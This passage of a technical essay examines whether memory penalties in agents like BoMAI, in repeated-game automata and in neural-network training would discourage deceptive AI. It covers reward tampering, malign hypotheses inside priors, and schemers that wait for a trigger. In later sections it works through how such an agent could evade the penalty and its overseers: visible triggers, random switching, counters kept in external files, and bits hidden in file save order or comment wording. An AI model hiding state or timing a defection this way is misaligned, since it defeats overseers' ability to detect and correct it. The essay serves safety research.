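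The instructions for doing this might add some control states, but perhaps only a few, because the machine already needs most of the code for modelling the outside world between episodes. Adding one state to 1,000 increases the memory score by about 0.0014 bits. That is more than zero, so the assumption would still hold, but the memory penalty would have almost no effect unless β were extremely small.

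### How severe the penalty has to be

The theorem holds in the limit as β approaches zero, and Cohen and colleagues do not say how small β must be. For their proof to keep the chance of failure below 1%, all the models that use more memory than μ must have a combined weight less than a hundredth of μ's. If N machines have the same number of states as μ, giving each one more cell of tape than μ makes its weight β times μ's, and their combined weight is Nβ times μ's. So β must at least be less than 1/(100N).

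If it takes a million bits to pick μ out of the N machines, each extra cell has to reduce a model's weight by a factor of more than 2^1,000,000, so a single bit of memory has to be penalized more than the entire description of the true world-model. Machines with one more control state and the same tape length are even closer to μ in memory use, so excluding them this way would take an even smaller β. A milder penalty might work in practice, because most of these machines predict badly and the data would soon rule them out, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

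A penalty this severe would also slow down learning. Suppose an accurate model needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one and is otherwise equally simple. At a million bits per cell, the accurate model starts a billion bits behind. If its better predictions gain it ten bits per episode, BoMAI will keep using the crude model for 100 million episodes.

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a related problem in 2019, in an online discussion of an earlier version of BoMAI that penalized computing time instead of memory. With a very small β, the agent would be useless. As β increased, the agent would become more capable and at some point unsafe. Nobody would know in advance where that point was, or whether the agent would be useful before reaching it. Michael Cohen, the lead author, suggested starting with a severe penalty and relaxing it gradually. Wei Dai replied that without knowing how wide the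 safe range was, one could still relax the penalty too far. Penalizing memory instead doesn't solve this problem, because β still has to be small enough to exclude tampering models and large enough to let the agent learn in a reasonable time.

Wei Dai also doubted that any constant penalty could matter in the long run, since evidence keeps accumulating while the penalty stays fixed. Evidence does eventually outweigh the penalty when two models make different predictions. But when they always make the same predictions on the path BoMAI takes, the evidence never favours either model, and the penalty keeps its full effect.

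### What holds before the limit

The theorem gives no episode by which BoMAI becomes benign. Cohen and colleagues offer an argument, which they acknowledge is "hand-waving", for expecting it to be safe from the start. BoMAI should quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. It should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans involving it.

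Christiano argued in the 2019 discussion that a guarantee about BoMAI's behavior in the limit is easier to obtain than it looks. If a model leads BoMAI to try tampering with its memory and the attempt fails, the model's prediction was false, so BoMAI gives that model less weight. This can happen only a finite number of times, so BoMAI would eventually stop trying even without a special prior. Such a guarantee is of little use if one attempt could do irreversible harm. Cohen replied that his construction was meant to make BoMAI's predictions about tampering correct without BoMAI having to try it.

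This objection also applies to the memory version. Unlike the argument from failed attempts, the memory penalty can disfavour the stored-reward model before BoMAI acts on it, but the theorem still allows any finite number of bad episodes. A successful attempt would be worse than a failed one, because the changed number in memory would confirm the stored-reward model. The theorem excludes that case only by assuming that nobody has tampered with the computer.

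Christiano also objected that the original prior penalized a world-model for each step it took during an episode, but not for the steps taken to produce the model's description beforehand. A short program could therefore simulate physics, calculate the right predictions for the first N episodes and store them in a table. In Christiano's example, the intended model takes at least 10^15 steps per episode and β is less than 0.999, so its penalty is more than a trillion bits. The table avoids nearly all of that penalty and adds only the few bits needed to specify N. The prior would favor the intended model only if N were so large that specifying it took over a trillion bits. Cohen conceded the point and later changed how the prior measured a model's complexity, before he and his co-authors replaced the time penalty with a memory penalty.

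In the final version, the machine can still calculate a table between episodes without penalty, but the table has to fit on the short tape during the episode. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, a complete table has about two million entries, one for each action sequence. A memory penalty therefore discourages such tables, though it has much less effect on a compact rule that the machine has worked out in advance.

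Switching the penalty from time to memory also helps with one of Wei Dai's objections. Simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer appears to take exponential time, so a time penalty would give an exact model of the world a tiny prior weight. BoMAI might then rely for a very long time on some faster predictor with aims of its own. But an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computation using only polynomial memory, by adding up its possible histories one at a time, so a memory penalty would count much less against the exact model.

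BoMAI has a reason to influence the operator even if its world-model is benign. Cohen and colleagues note that it will aim for convincing answers, which need not be correct. They do not consider this dangerous, because people could discover the errors afterwards and adjust the design. Wei Dai was less confident. He worried that BoMAI might persuade the operator to adopt a world view that called for generous rewards, and that the operator might then spread that view outside. Theorems about BoMAI's aims would not prevent that spread, because BoMAI would not be aiming at it.

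### Hypotheses that contain reasoning agents

A predictor may contain agents with goals even if its programmers never intended it to. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* makes this argument about the Solomonoff prior, which penalizes only program length. To predict what a person will type next, a program could simulate our universe and read off the typing, or it could simulate a simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. If the second program is shorter, it has more weight. The simpler universe's inhabitants could predict us correctly for a long time and then alter their predictions to influence an important decision.

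The essay estimates that such a universe could take as little as 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to simple rules. Identifying an important decision in our own world might take a million bytes or more. The essay argues that the later misbehaviour adds nothing to the program's length, because the inhabitants arrive at it by their own reasoning.

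A penalty on all the memory a program uses would count heavily against such a hypothesis. Suppose the detour through another universe made the program a million bytes, or eight million bits, shorter. If the penalty were one bit per cell of memory, it would outweigh that saving if the detour needed nine million more cells than a direct model of our world. A grid of 3,000 by 3,000 cells takes that much memory, and a civilisation would presumably need a far larger grid.

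The program could avoid storing the grid by recomputing each cell from its neighbours' earlier states. A depth-first recomputation still needs roughly ten bits of memory for every tick of the simulated universe, or ten billion bits if the inhabitants appear after a billion ticks. A direct model that needed less memory than that would have the advantage. Wei Dai suggested that a penalty on computation would favour a reasoner written directly into the program over one that evolved in a simulated universe. A memory penalty should do the same, because the directly written reasoner would need much less memory, so the penalty might not exclude it.

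BoMAI's prior gives weaker protection than a penalty on all memory, because it doesn't penalise memory used between episodes. A simulated civilisation could exist entirely on the unlimited tape. Between episodes, its members could work out a compact set of predictions, leave it on the short tape for the next episode, and decide when to stop predicting honestly. The hypothesis would eventually lose its weight by making false predictions, but perhaps only after it had done harm. Christiano had observed that the original theorem also allowed simulated agents to cause trouble any finite number of times.

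In the 2019 discussion, Rohin Shah described a hypothesis whose false predictions BoMAI might never detect. It predicts the correct reward for an action that its hidden reasoner favours, and zero for alternatives that would yield more. BoMAI then chooses the favoured action and receives the predicted reward. As long as this reward is at least as high as that of the mentor's best action, BoMAI has no reason to try the alternatives. Cohen answered that if the reasoner chose the action for its effects outside the room, modelling those effects would take extra computation, so the prior would assign the hypothesis a lower probability.

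That answer is less convincing for the memory version. The reasoner could compare outside effects between episodes, when memory use isn't penalised, and leave only a list of favoured actions on the short tape. The list takes some memory, but the hypothesis saves memory by not modelling what would happen after the other actions. The true model must model those actions too, so its tape must be long enough for whichever needs the most memory.

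Such a hypothesis appears to meet the formal definition of benign, because the rewards it predicts depend only on events in the room and on a list made before the episode. If it does, the theorem would not exclude it at any value of β, even though the agent would be acting on behalf of a reasoner with goals in the outside world.

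## Which goals need memory and which do not

Cohen and colleagues penalize the memory BoMAI uses to model the world. A designer could instead penalize the memory a policy uses to choose actions. If the penalty applied to carried state, the information an agent keeps from one time step to the next, pursuing some goals would incur a larger penalty than pursuing others.

### Goals in view and goals in memory

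In a hypothetical variant of CoinRun, the coin appears briefly in one of 64 places when a level starts, then stays invisible until the character touches it. An agent with a *visible goal*, such as going right, can choose every move from the current frame, so it needs only one memory state and keeps no information between frames.

A *remembered goal* depends on something the agent saw earlier. An agent whose goal is to return to where it saw the coin has to act differently in two levels that look identical now but had the coin in different places. Each of the 64 possible places requires its own continuation, so by Kalai and Stanford's count, the policy needs at least 64 states, or six bits of memory.

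A *switching goal* changes when some condition holds. How much memory it needs depends on the condition, as three versions of "go right, then left" illustrate:

| Goal | What the agent has to carry | States | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go right | Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Return to the coin seen earlier | The coin's place | 64 | 6 |
| Go left whenever a red lamp is on | Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Go left for good once a red lamp has flashed | Whether it has flashed | 2 | 1 |
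| Go left for good after a million steps | The number of steps so far | 1,000,001 | 20 |

These are minimums, and they leave out any memory the agent needs for running and jumping.

### How the penalty can favour the wrong goal

Suppose the designers want the agent to return to the coin, but every training level has the coin at the right-hand end. A memory penalty then favours going right, provided that four premises hold:

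1. Going right and returning to the coin earn the same reward on the training levels.
2. Returning to the coin takes six bits of carried state that going right does not.
3. The agent does not already carry those bits for some other purpose.
4. The learning method gives less weight to policies that carry more, and no other bias makes up for it.

If each bit halves a policy's weight, going right starts with odds of 64 to one, and training on these levels never changes them.

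The first premise no longer holds once the designers move some coins. By the earlier arithmetic for CoinRun, eight rewarded levels with moved coins are enough to reverse odds of 64 to one. If the weight halves with each additional state rather than each additional bit, the odds start at 2^63 to one and reversing them takes 75 such levels.

The second premise follows from the behaviour, but only for an agent that goes straight to the coin. An agent that searched the whole level would also find the coin, using less memory but taking more steps. A memory penalty might therefore produce an agent that seeks coins but searches for them again instead of remembering where they were.

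The third premise is the most doubtful in complicated tasks. An agent that has to avoid monsters outside the frame may already keep a map of the level. If the map includes the coin's location, returning to the coin takes no extra memory. The fourth premise is about real training, so an argument about automata can't establish it.

The penalty can also favour the intended goal. Suppose the coin stays visible, but in training it always lies where the previous level's coin lay. Going to the visible coin takes no memory, whereas going to the previous coin's place takes six bits, so the penalty works against the proxy. In general, the penalty favours goals that an agent can pursue using only what it currently observes. That is a problem when people want something that depends on the past, such as following an instruction from an hour ago or not paying the same bill twice.

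### Players who cannot count to the last round

Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied how limits on memory affect strategies that involve waiting. Their standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version in *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5.

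Suppose two players play a prisoner's dilemma for T rounds and both know T. In the last round there is no future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Since nothing they do in the round before can change that, they defect then too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. In experiments, however, people often cooperate.

This reasoning can fail when memory is limited. If one player uses tit-for-tat, the other player's best reply is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2. An automaton needs T states to do this, because it has to count the rounds. If both players have at least two states but fewer than T, mutual tit-for-tat is therefore an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

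Neyman announced a much stronger result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). For any whole number k and a long enough game of T rounds, if the limit on each player's automaton is between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium whose average payoff is within 1/k of full cooperation. This includes players with T² states, who could easily count to T. According to Halpern and Pass, the strategies in such equilibria make the players remember a short history of random moves, which uses up many states. A player who used those states to count could not respond correctly to the other player's opening moves.

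Very large automata remove the effect. Neyman shows that if the number of states grows exponentially with T, at a fast enough rate, the game has the same equilibrium payoffs as it does with no limit on states, so both players defect throughout. In a game of a million rounds, tracking T² states takes 40 bits, while tracking exponentially many takes on the order of a million, enough to record the whole game.

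*Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the result to other two-player games and requires only one player to have an upper limit well below exponential. Limits on program length can work similarly. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* cites Lacote's 2005 finding that players can sustain cooperation in finitely repeated games only if the description length of one player's strategy is substantially smaller than the number of rounds.

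### States that nobody uses

Neyman caps memory, whereas other game theorists penalize players for having more of it. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, trace the idea of penalizing computation to Ariel Rubinstein. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986), the game never ends, and each player takes a tiny penalty per round for every state in its automaton, whether or not it uses that state. Players care first about their average payoff and prefer fewer states only when average payoffs are tied.

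One of Rubinstein's examples is the "grim" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. The whole automaton has two states:

| State | Action | Next state if the other player cooperates | Next state if the other player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting (start) | Cooperate | Trusting | Punishing |
| Punishing | Defect | Punishing | Punishing |

When two of these automata meet, both stay in the Trusting state forever. Either player could delete the Punishing state, get the same payoff and save a fee, so two grim automata are not in equilibrium. Neither are two tit-for-tat automata, for the same reason. Once a player deletes the state, its automaton always cooperates, and the other player would then do better by defecting.

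Rubinstein also lets players discard states as the game goes on, which eliminates any state that is useful only in the opening rounds. In his version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. He proves that players then cannot sustain full cooperation. They either defect constantly or take turns exploiting each other, which gives each an average of 1 if they alternate equally. Players keep the states that carry out a threat only if they also use those states in ordinary play.

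*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) derives strong conditions that every equilibrium must meet when players dislike complexity. As a result, according to *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014), even when players use complexity only to break ties, some feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it can secure alone are no longer equilibrium payoffs.

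Limiting memory thus helped cooperation in Neyman's finite games, because defecting in the last round took extra memory. Penalizing memory use prevented cooperation in Rubinstein's infinite games, because players needed the extra memory to punish a defector. A memory penalty on an AI system would likewise discourage behaviour that needs extra memory, whether or not that behaviour was harmful. It could remove a hidden plan to defect, but it could also remove a safety response that the system never needed during training.

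### What carries over to a policy that waits

With different labels, the grim automaton describes an agent that behaves well until it sees some signal and misbehaves from then on. If the signal never appears in training, the agent never enters the second state, and a one-state policy that always behaves well gets the same reward. A penalty on every state, used or not, would favour the simpler policy.

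The count of states also carries over, because it depends only on behaviour. A policy that behaves well for a million identical steps and then switches needs as many states as the million-step clock. Hubinger and colleagues' deceptive agent needs far fewer, because it goes to corner A for just two training episodes and to corner B afterwards. It has to distinguish the first episode, the second and all later ones, which takes two bits of memory that persist between episodes. If the designers reset the agent's memory after each episode and nothing it observes reveals the episode number, it cannot follow the plan.

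The reason for acquiring memory doesn't carry over from the games to training. In the games, a player chooses its automaton knowing the payoffs, including the 2 points it can gain in the last round, and weighs that gain against the penalty for the memory needed to count rounds. A learning algorithm selects a policy using only the rewards in training. If a policy waits until training is over to misbehave, the benefit comes too late to give it an advantage over a policy that never misbehaves. When the two are otherwise equal, even a tiny memory penalty favours the policy that never misbehaves, so the argument against waiting is stronger in training than in the games.

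However, the two policies may differ in other ways. As the earlier arguments about program length suggested, a deceptive program might store a shorter goal, which could save more bits than waiting requires. Rubinstein's players are also perfect optimisers, since he leaves out the difficulty of finding the best automaton, but gradient descent may leave an unused mode in place because nothing in training removes it.

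Neyman's trick of filling up the other player's memory has a parallel in training. Capping an agent's memory at what the task needs can make the agent less likely to learn a counter, but the agent would then have no memory left for anything unexpected.

### Counting is cheap in bits

As the million-step clock example showed, a penalty on bits discourages a long wait far less than a penalty on states does. The same is true in the games. Suppose a player could gain 2 by defecting in the last round but lost 0.1 for every extra state. Counting rounds would be worthwhile only in games of up to about 20 rounds. If the penalty were 0.1 per extra bit instead, counting would be worthwhile in games of up to about a million rounds.

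Halpern and Pass combine a fixed penalty for using any memory at all with discounting, which makes later payoffs count for less. If each round's payoff is multiplied by a further factor δ, the gain from defecting in the last of N rounds is worth 2δ^N. They prove that mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium whenever the penalty is at least that large, δ is between 0.5 and 1, and N is more than 2. With δ = 0.99, the penalty has to be about 0.73 for 100 rounds, but less than 0.0001 for 1,000. A smaller penalty is enough in the longer game because the gain from defecting comes later and is discounted more. The larger counter needed to track the rounds makes no difference, since the penalty is fixed. An agent that didn't discount the future would not be deterred in this way.

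An agent could wait using even less memory by switching at random, with a probability of one in a million at each step. It would need only one bit, to remember that it has switched. It would wait a million steps on average, but it would have only a 37% chance of getting through a million training steps without switching. To raise that chance to 99%, it would have to make switching about a hundred times rarer, and it would then wait about 100 million steps on average. Similarly, Halpern and Pass rule out random defection without memory in their game because such a strategy is at least as likely to defect too early as to defect first in the last round.

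The learning method still penalizes each bit of memory, but if it penalizes program length at the same rate, a deceptive policy could offset the clock's 20 bits with a program just 20 bits shorter.

### A trigger in plain view

An agent does not have to count rounds if it can observe when to act. Rubinstein uses this to prove a lemma. If one player keeps a state only to count rounds, and the other player changes its action when the count ends anyway, the first player can drop the state and take its timing from the other's move. Halpern and Pass mention that competitive swimmers use lap counters, and suggest testing whether remembering the round number takes people effort by showing them how many rounds remain. If people then behave differently, the effort of remembering was probably part of what kept them cooperating.

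An agent that responds to a visible trigger, such as a date, a user's name or a particular file, also needs no carried state. Recognising the trigger does take weights, which count towards description length. A memory penalty would therefore discourage internal clocks much more than visible triggers, and might lead a learner to use a visible trigger instead of a clock. Overseers can test for a visible trigger by showing it to the agent, but only if they guess what it is.

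Some triggers are hard to recognise at a glance, such as an opportunity that may be a trap set by the overseers. Carlsmith argues that a schemer that is too cautious may help its overseers solve the problem of controlling AI before it acts, and that if it spends too much effort on checking, its work suffers and training penalises it. If the clues arrive one at a time, the agent also has to remember how they add up. Suppose each clue doubles or halves the odds that the opportunity is real, and the agent starts at even odds and wants about a thousand to one before it acts. It then needs ten more clues in favour than against. A tally from −10 to 10 fits into five bits, so even this careful agent needs less memory than the million-step clock.

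### Goals that stay in the weights

A goal that never changes does not need carried state, because the network's weights can hold it. This includes long-term goals, since a goal can concern the distant future without requiring information about the past. For example, someone building a wall over ten years can look at the wall each morning to see what to do next. An agent needs carried state only when its next action depends on past events that it can no longer observe.

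A deceptive agent's decision to play along can work in the same way. The agent can derive it afresh at each step, which takes working memory, or the decision can be stored in the weights. Neither requires carried state. Carlsmith notes that if the decision is stored, training might fix the conclusion "do well in training" in place and remove the goal that originally led to it, so the agent would no longer be scheming.

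Active deception takes more memory than patience does. Carlsmith observes that an innocent person can just recall what happened on the night of a murder, while the murderer has to invent details and keep them consistent. Similarly, a lying agent has to remember what it made up, whereas a truthful one can often check the facts again. Remembering 50 invented details of 20 bits each takes 1,000 bits, fifty times as many as the clock needs. A memory penalty would therefore fall more heavily on an agent that sabotaged its work and covered it up than on one that behaved perfectly until an obvious opportunity arose. Carlsmith points out that a schemer can choose to behave well and wait, although it then gives up the chance to weaken its overseers in the meantime and may even help them.

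### Memory kept outside the network

The number of states a strategy needs depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Rubinstein's tit-for-tat automaton has two states because it has to record the other player's last move. Halpern and Pass count only one state for the same strategy, because in their version each player sees that move before choosing again. The strategy still depends on the past, but the game stores the information, so a penalty on the player's memory doesn't apply.

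An agent that can write to its surroundings can create such storage. It could write the step number in a file, read it at the next step and add one. The network would carry nothing between steps, yet the agent as a whole would have a perfect clock. Files could also preserve a decision to play along, a tally of clues or the details of a cover story. Resetting the network's hidden state would not erase files that outlast the episode. Lasting notes therefore weaken the argument from memory, as well as the argument from runtime.

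To close this gap, a penalty would have to cover everything the agent can both change and later observe, including a language model's own earlier output. Limiting the size of the notes would not be enough, because a 20-bit counter would add only 0.0025% to 100 kilobytes (800,000 bits) of legitimate notes. A per-bit penalty strict enough to discourage the counter would also discourage the notes the agent needs for its work.

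People can read notes in a file, unlike a hidden state, so an overseer who finds a step counter with no purpose can ask why it is there. But an agent can also store information in ways that don't look like notes. Ten files can be saved in 3,628,800 different orders, so the order in which the agent last saved them can encode 21 bits, one more than the million-step clock needs. The agent could also use the layout of its code or the wording of a comment. Deleting its transcript and notes between episodes would leave these traces in place, unless the designers also restored the environment to its original condition.

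## Whether training makes networks economise on memory

A memory penalty can influence which goal a network learns only if something in training imposes it. The network's dimensions cap its memory but don't impose such a penalty, because once engineers have fixed them, every setting of the weights takes the same time and memory to run.

Training tends to favour small weights. Most developers use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly after each update. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, lists other features of training that have a similar effect, including random noise and stopping early. An objection to any prediction based on runtime or memory is therefore that gradient descent holds time and space fixed and selects for a low *norm*, a measure of the overall size of the weights. If this objection is right, memory matters only where solutions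 that use less of it can also have smaller weights, which depends on the architecture.

### Small weights and short programs

For one kind of network, Musat proves that the norm measures program length. A *looped transformer* applies the same block of layers repeatedly until a designated output tells it to stop. Its weights are multiples of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum size. Its context starts with the input and gains one position on every pass, so it never runs out of room. The norm is the sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to a power p, which is 2 for standard weight decay. For a function f with description length K(f), the smallest norm of any such network that computes f satisfies:

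smallest norm ÷ δ^p ≈ K(f) ÷ log₂ K(f)

The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If every nonzero weight has the minimum size δ, the left-hand side is the number of nonzero weights.

A network needs fewer nonzero weights than the program has bits because the position of a weight also carries information. Musat turns a network into a program by removing the neurons with no incoming weights and listing the positions of the remaining nonzero weights. Each position takes about log₂ N bits, where N is the number of those weights. He turns a program into a network by storing it as a pattern of zero and nonzero entries in a large matrix. A small circuit reads the matrix, and the rest of the network acts as a universal computer that uses the context as its tape.

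By this formula, a million-bit program needs about 50,000 weights, each worth about 20 bits. But the approximation improves very slowly as the string gets longer. The matrix in Musat's construction would have about 375,000 nonzero entries for a million-bit string, and even for a trillion bits it would have about twice as many as the formula gives. The theorem is therefore too imprecise to compare two programs that differ by only 20 bits, such as one with a million-step clock and one without.

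Neither runtime nor working memory appears in the formula. In the eight-move puzzle, depth-first and breadth-first search are both short programs, so they could have similar norms even though depth-first search needs about 250 bits of working memory and breadth-first search needs about 20 billion. The network stores this information in its context and applies the same weights at every position. Musat also lets the network's intermediate values be exact fractions, so a single value can hold any number of bits. He leaves networks with limited memory or time to future work.

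The weight norm penalizes memory when each memory cell has its own weights. In a simple recurrent network, every hidden unit that stores something about the past needs at least one nonzero incoming weight, so a counter spread over 20 units needs at least 20 nonzero weights, however high it counts. A transformer can store more by lengthening its context, which adds no weights. Weight decay should therefore discourage storing information in the recurrent network's hidden units but have no such direct effect on a transformer's context. This is an inference from how the two architectures share weights, and no theorem here establishes it for trained networks.

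Some theorists think learners should economise on program length. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that no learner can get its first inductive bias from data, and that the best available bias favours programs that are short given the information already at hand. They see preliminary evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate this ideal. Their ideal learner has unlimited computing power, so it gains nothing by preferring programs that use little memory.

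### Small weights and small circuits

A network without loops or shared weights needs separate weights for every operation it performs. Its norm should therefore depend more on the total number of operations than on program length, and Jacot proves a version of this for residual networks. He considers real-valued functions that a circuit can approximate to within an error ε using at most c × ε^(−γ) gates, where c and γ are constants and γ describes how quickly the circuit has to grow as the error shrinks. His theorem applies to hard functions, for which γ is greater than 2. He infers a γ of about 18 for language models from their published error rates. At that value, halving the error can multiply the number of gates by about 262,000.

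His measure of a network's complexity, R, is roughly the sum of the sizes of its weights, each multiplied by how strongly it affects the output. One half of the proof shows that all but about R² ÷ ε² of the connections can be deleted without changing the output by more than ε, and that the remaining network corresponds to a small circuit. The other half shows how to build residual networks with a limited R from small circuits. But converting a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so minimising R could produce a circuit with a trillion gates where a million would do.

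Jacot's guarantee is too loose to determine even whether a network would learn search or a table in the puzzle. The table has about 11 million entries, while a circuit that simply unrolls the depth-first search needs separate gates for each of 100 million final positions. A strict penalty on circuit size would probably favour the table. But 100 million is far less than the square of 11 million, so a learner could meet the guarantee with either.

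The theorem also uses a different measure from ordinary training. Jacot avoids the usual sum of squared weights because in deep fully connected networks it tracks a kind of rank instead of circuit size. His bounds depend on the function's smoothness as well as the size of its circuit, so by this measure a function with a sudden jump can be hard for a network even if a small circuit can compute it. He does not prove that gradient descent reaches a nearly minimal circuit, and leaves that for later work.

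A learner that prefers short programs can need far less data than one that prefers small circuits. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) compares a learner that picks the shortest program consistent with its data with one that picks the consistent circuit with the shortest description. Neither learner takes working memory into account. The paper's results for circuits also hold for simple neural networks that never reuse a weight. On some problems with n-bit inputs, the circuit learner needs at least on the order of 2^n ÷ n times as many examples, though the functions involved take an extremely long time to compute. If programs must finish in polynomial time, the program learner's advantage still grows almost in proportion to n on some problems. Programs, unlike circuits, can loop, so architectures that reuse weights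 should be more favourable to search, which repeats the same few steps for every candidate.

### How many weight settings compute the same function

A network could prefer simple functions even without weight decay, because many more settings of its weights may compute a simple function than a complicated one. Goodfire AI uses this idea to bound the errors of a learner that starts with equal weight on every setting in a bounded region and updates by Bayes' rule. Over n yes-or-no predictions, the bound for any particular setting w is:

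expected total error ≤ expected error of w + nε + log₂(1 ÷ V)

Errors are measured in bits, and V is the fraction of settings in the region whose predictions stay within ε of w's on every possible input. A smaller ε reduces the second term but usually increases the third, because fewer settings have predictions that close to w's. The bound holds even if the inputs change after training, because V is defined over all possible inputs.

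Like the version for programs, the bound has no term for memory; the architecture only sets a cap on it. Goodfire AI conjectures that a learner based on programs would predict almost as well as the network if it had enough time and memory to simulate the network. The converse probably fails for some architectures. For example, a family of polynomials would count as an architecture under the post's definition, and there is little reason to expect random polynomials to behave like random programs.

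A theorem by Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, connects volume to width. They draw each weight of a wide network at random from Q values, one of which is zero, and ask how likely the result is to compute the same function as some narrow network of the same depth. Take a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of w neurons and a single output, and suppose m hidden neurons are enough for the function. The wide network computes it if m of its neurons copy the narrow network's weights and all the others have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other neurons can then take any value. This fixes dm incoming weights and w outgoing ones, so the probability is at least:

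Q^−(dm + w)

In a network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and four possible values per weight, a function that needs ten hidden neurons has a description length of at most 4,000 bits by this count, and one that needs 20 has at most 6,000. Specifying every weight would take 202,000 bits. Functions that a narrow network can compute therefore occupy a surprisingly large share of a wide network's weight space.

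The limit on description length measures weight storage, which increases with width in a fully connected network, rather than working memory. In the example, each extra neuron raises the limit by 200 bits. If a neuron's output takes up 16 bits of working memory, that amounts to a penalty of 12.5 bits for each bit of memory, far steeper than the one bit per bit assumed for the puzzle. However, all 200 bits come from the neuron's 100 incoming weights, and a neuron with ten inputs would add only 20.

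In an image network that applies the same filters everywhere, a larger image makes a filter layer wider without adding weights to it. A layer with ten filters holds 40,960 values for an image of 64 by 64 pixels and a hundred times as many for one of 640 by 640. Buzaglo and colleagues extend their theorem to such networks, and the limit on description length depends on the number and size of the filters. The larger image adds to this limit only through the final layer, which has a separate weight for each value it reads. Likewise, a longer context increases the working memory a transformer needs but not its number of weights.

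The theorem has other limits as a guide to memory. It sets a minimum on the volume of a function that needs ten neurons, but no maximum on the volume of one that needs twenty. It also compares only networks of equal depth, so it cannot show whether random weights favour a narrow network with many layers over a wide one with few.

The preference for narrow functions may also matter less as networks grow. If the network in the example had a million hidden neurons, the limits for the two functions would be about 2,002,000 and 2,004,000 bits, nearly all of them for switching off unused neurons. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove that random sampling can fail to generalise when networks are extremely wide. Their networks multiply several weight matrices together to reconstruct a low-rank matrix (one whose rows are all combinations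 of a few basic rows) from incomplete measurements. The learner draws random weights until a setting fits the measurements. With certain activation functions, as the width increases, this learner eventually does no better than one that draws a single setting and ignores the data. Gradient descent did well at every width in their experiments. Adding layers, by contrast, improves random sampling in linear networks with suitably scaled weights until it generalises perfectly.

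Musat shows that if one draws the weights of ever larger looped transformers independently at random, either small norms become vanishingly rare or almost no network ever outputs anything. His theorem about the smallest norm therefore does not imply that random weights favour short programs.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tests how far volume explains what gradient descent does. It estimates the test accuracy of a typical random network that fits its training images perfectly, using networks whose weights can take only two values and a statistical sampling method that can count extremely rare weight settings. The table compares these estimates with the accuracy gradient descent reaches for a network of about 76,000 weights, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

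| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

With more training images, gradient descent's advantage over random sampling shrinks from about 30 percentage points to 13.5 on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. This is because additional images rule out more of the networks that would fail on the test images. Additional CoinRun levels of the original design, however, rule out neither going right nor seeking the coin, so the two methods could still differ in the goals they produce however many such levels are used.

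### What gradient descent finds

A few results describe the training process itself, whereas the theorems about norms describe the best possible solution and those about volume describe a typical random one. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) contains the result most relevant to memory. It covers networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with weight decay and a little added noise. In the limit of infinite width, long training and vanishing noise, the neurons' incoming weights and biases line up along a finite number of directions. Two neurons that share a direction always produce outputs in a fixed ratio, so together they hold only one number. In one experiment, a network with 1,000 hidden neurons ended up with only a few distinct directions.

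Here training does reduce how much the hidden layer holds. The number of directions is at most 2P − 1, where P is the number of ways a flat cut can divide the training inputs into two groups. But P depends only on the inputs, so the limit is the same whether the correct outputs follow a simple rule or a complicated one. Liang and colleagues also show that no two directions respond to the training inputs in the same pattern. The result therefore rules out one kind of redundancy, but it does not show that training tends to find the solution with the fewest directions. It also does not cover carried state, since these networks have none.

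Other results on training dynamics are mixed. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) studies a simple linear model that multiplies several weights together for each input. Starting from small weights, gradient descent finds solutions that ignore most inputs, and its step size affects how strongly it favours them. If an agent ignored most of its past observations in the same way, it would have less to remember. By contrast, *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that a shallow network trained on high-dimensional random data ends up close to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Such solutions typically spread small weights over many features. Gradient descent therefore has no single preference that would translate into a memory penalty for every architecture.

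Training can also miss a simple solution that its own objective favours. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025), the objective is the sum of a transformer's errors and the description length of its weights. The number of layers limits the transformer's computing time, and the context length limits its memory. Shaw and colleagues prove that, for some objectives of this kind, the best solution compresses any dataset as well as the best program within those limits, to within a fixed number of bits.

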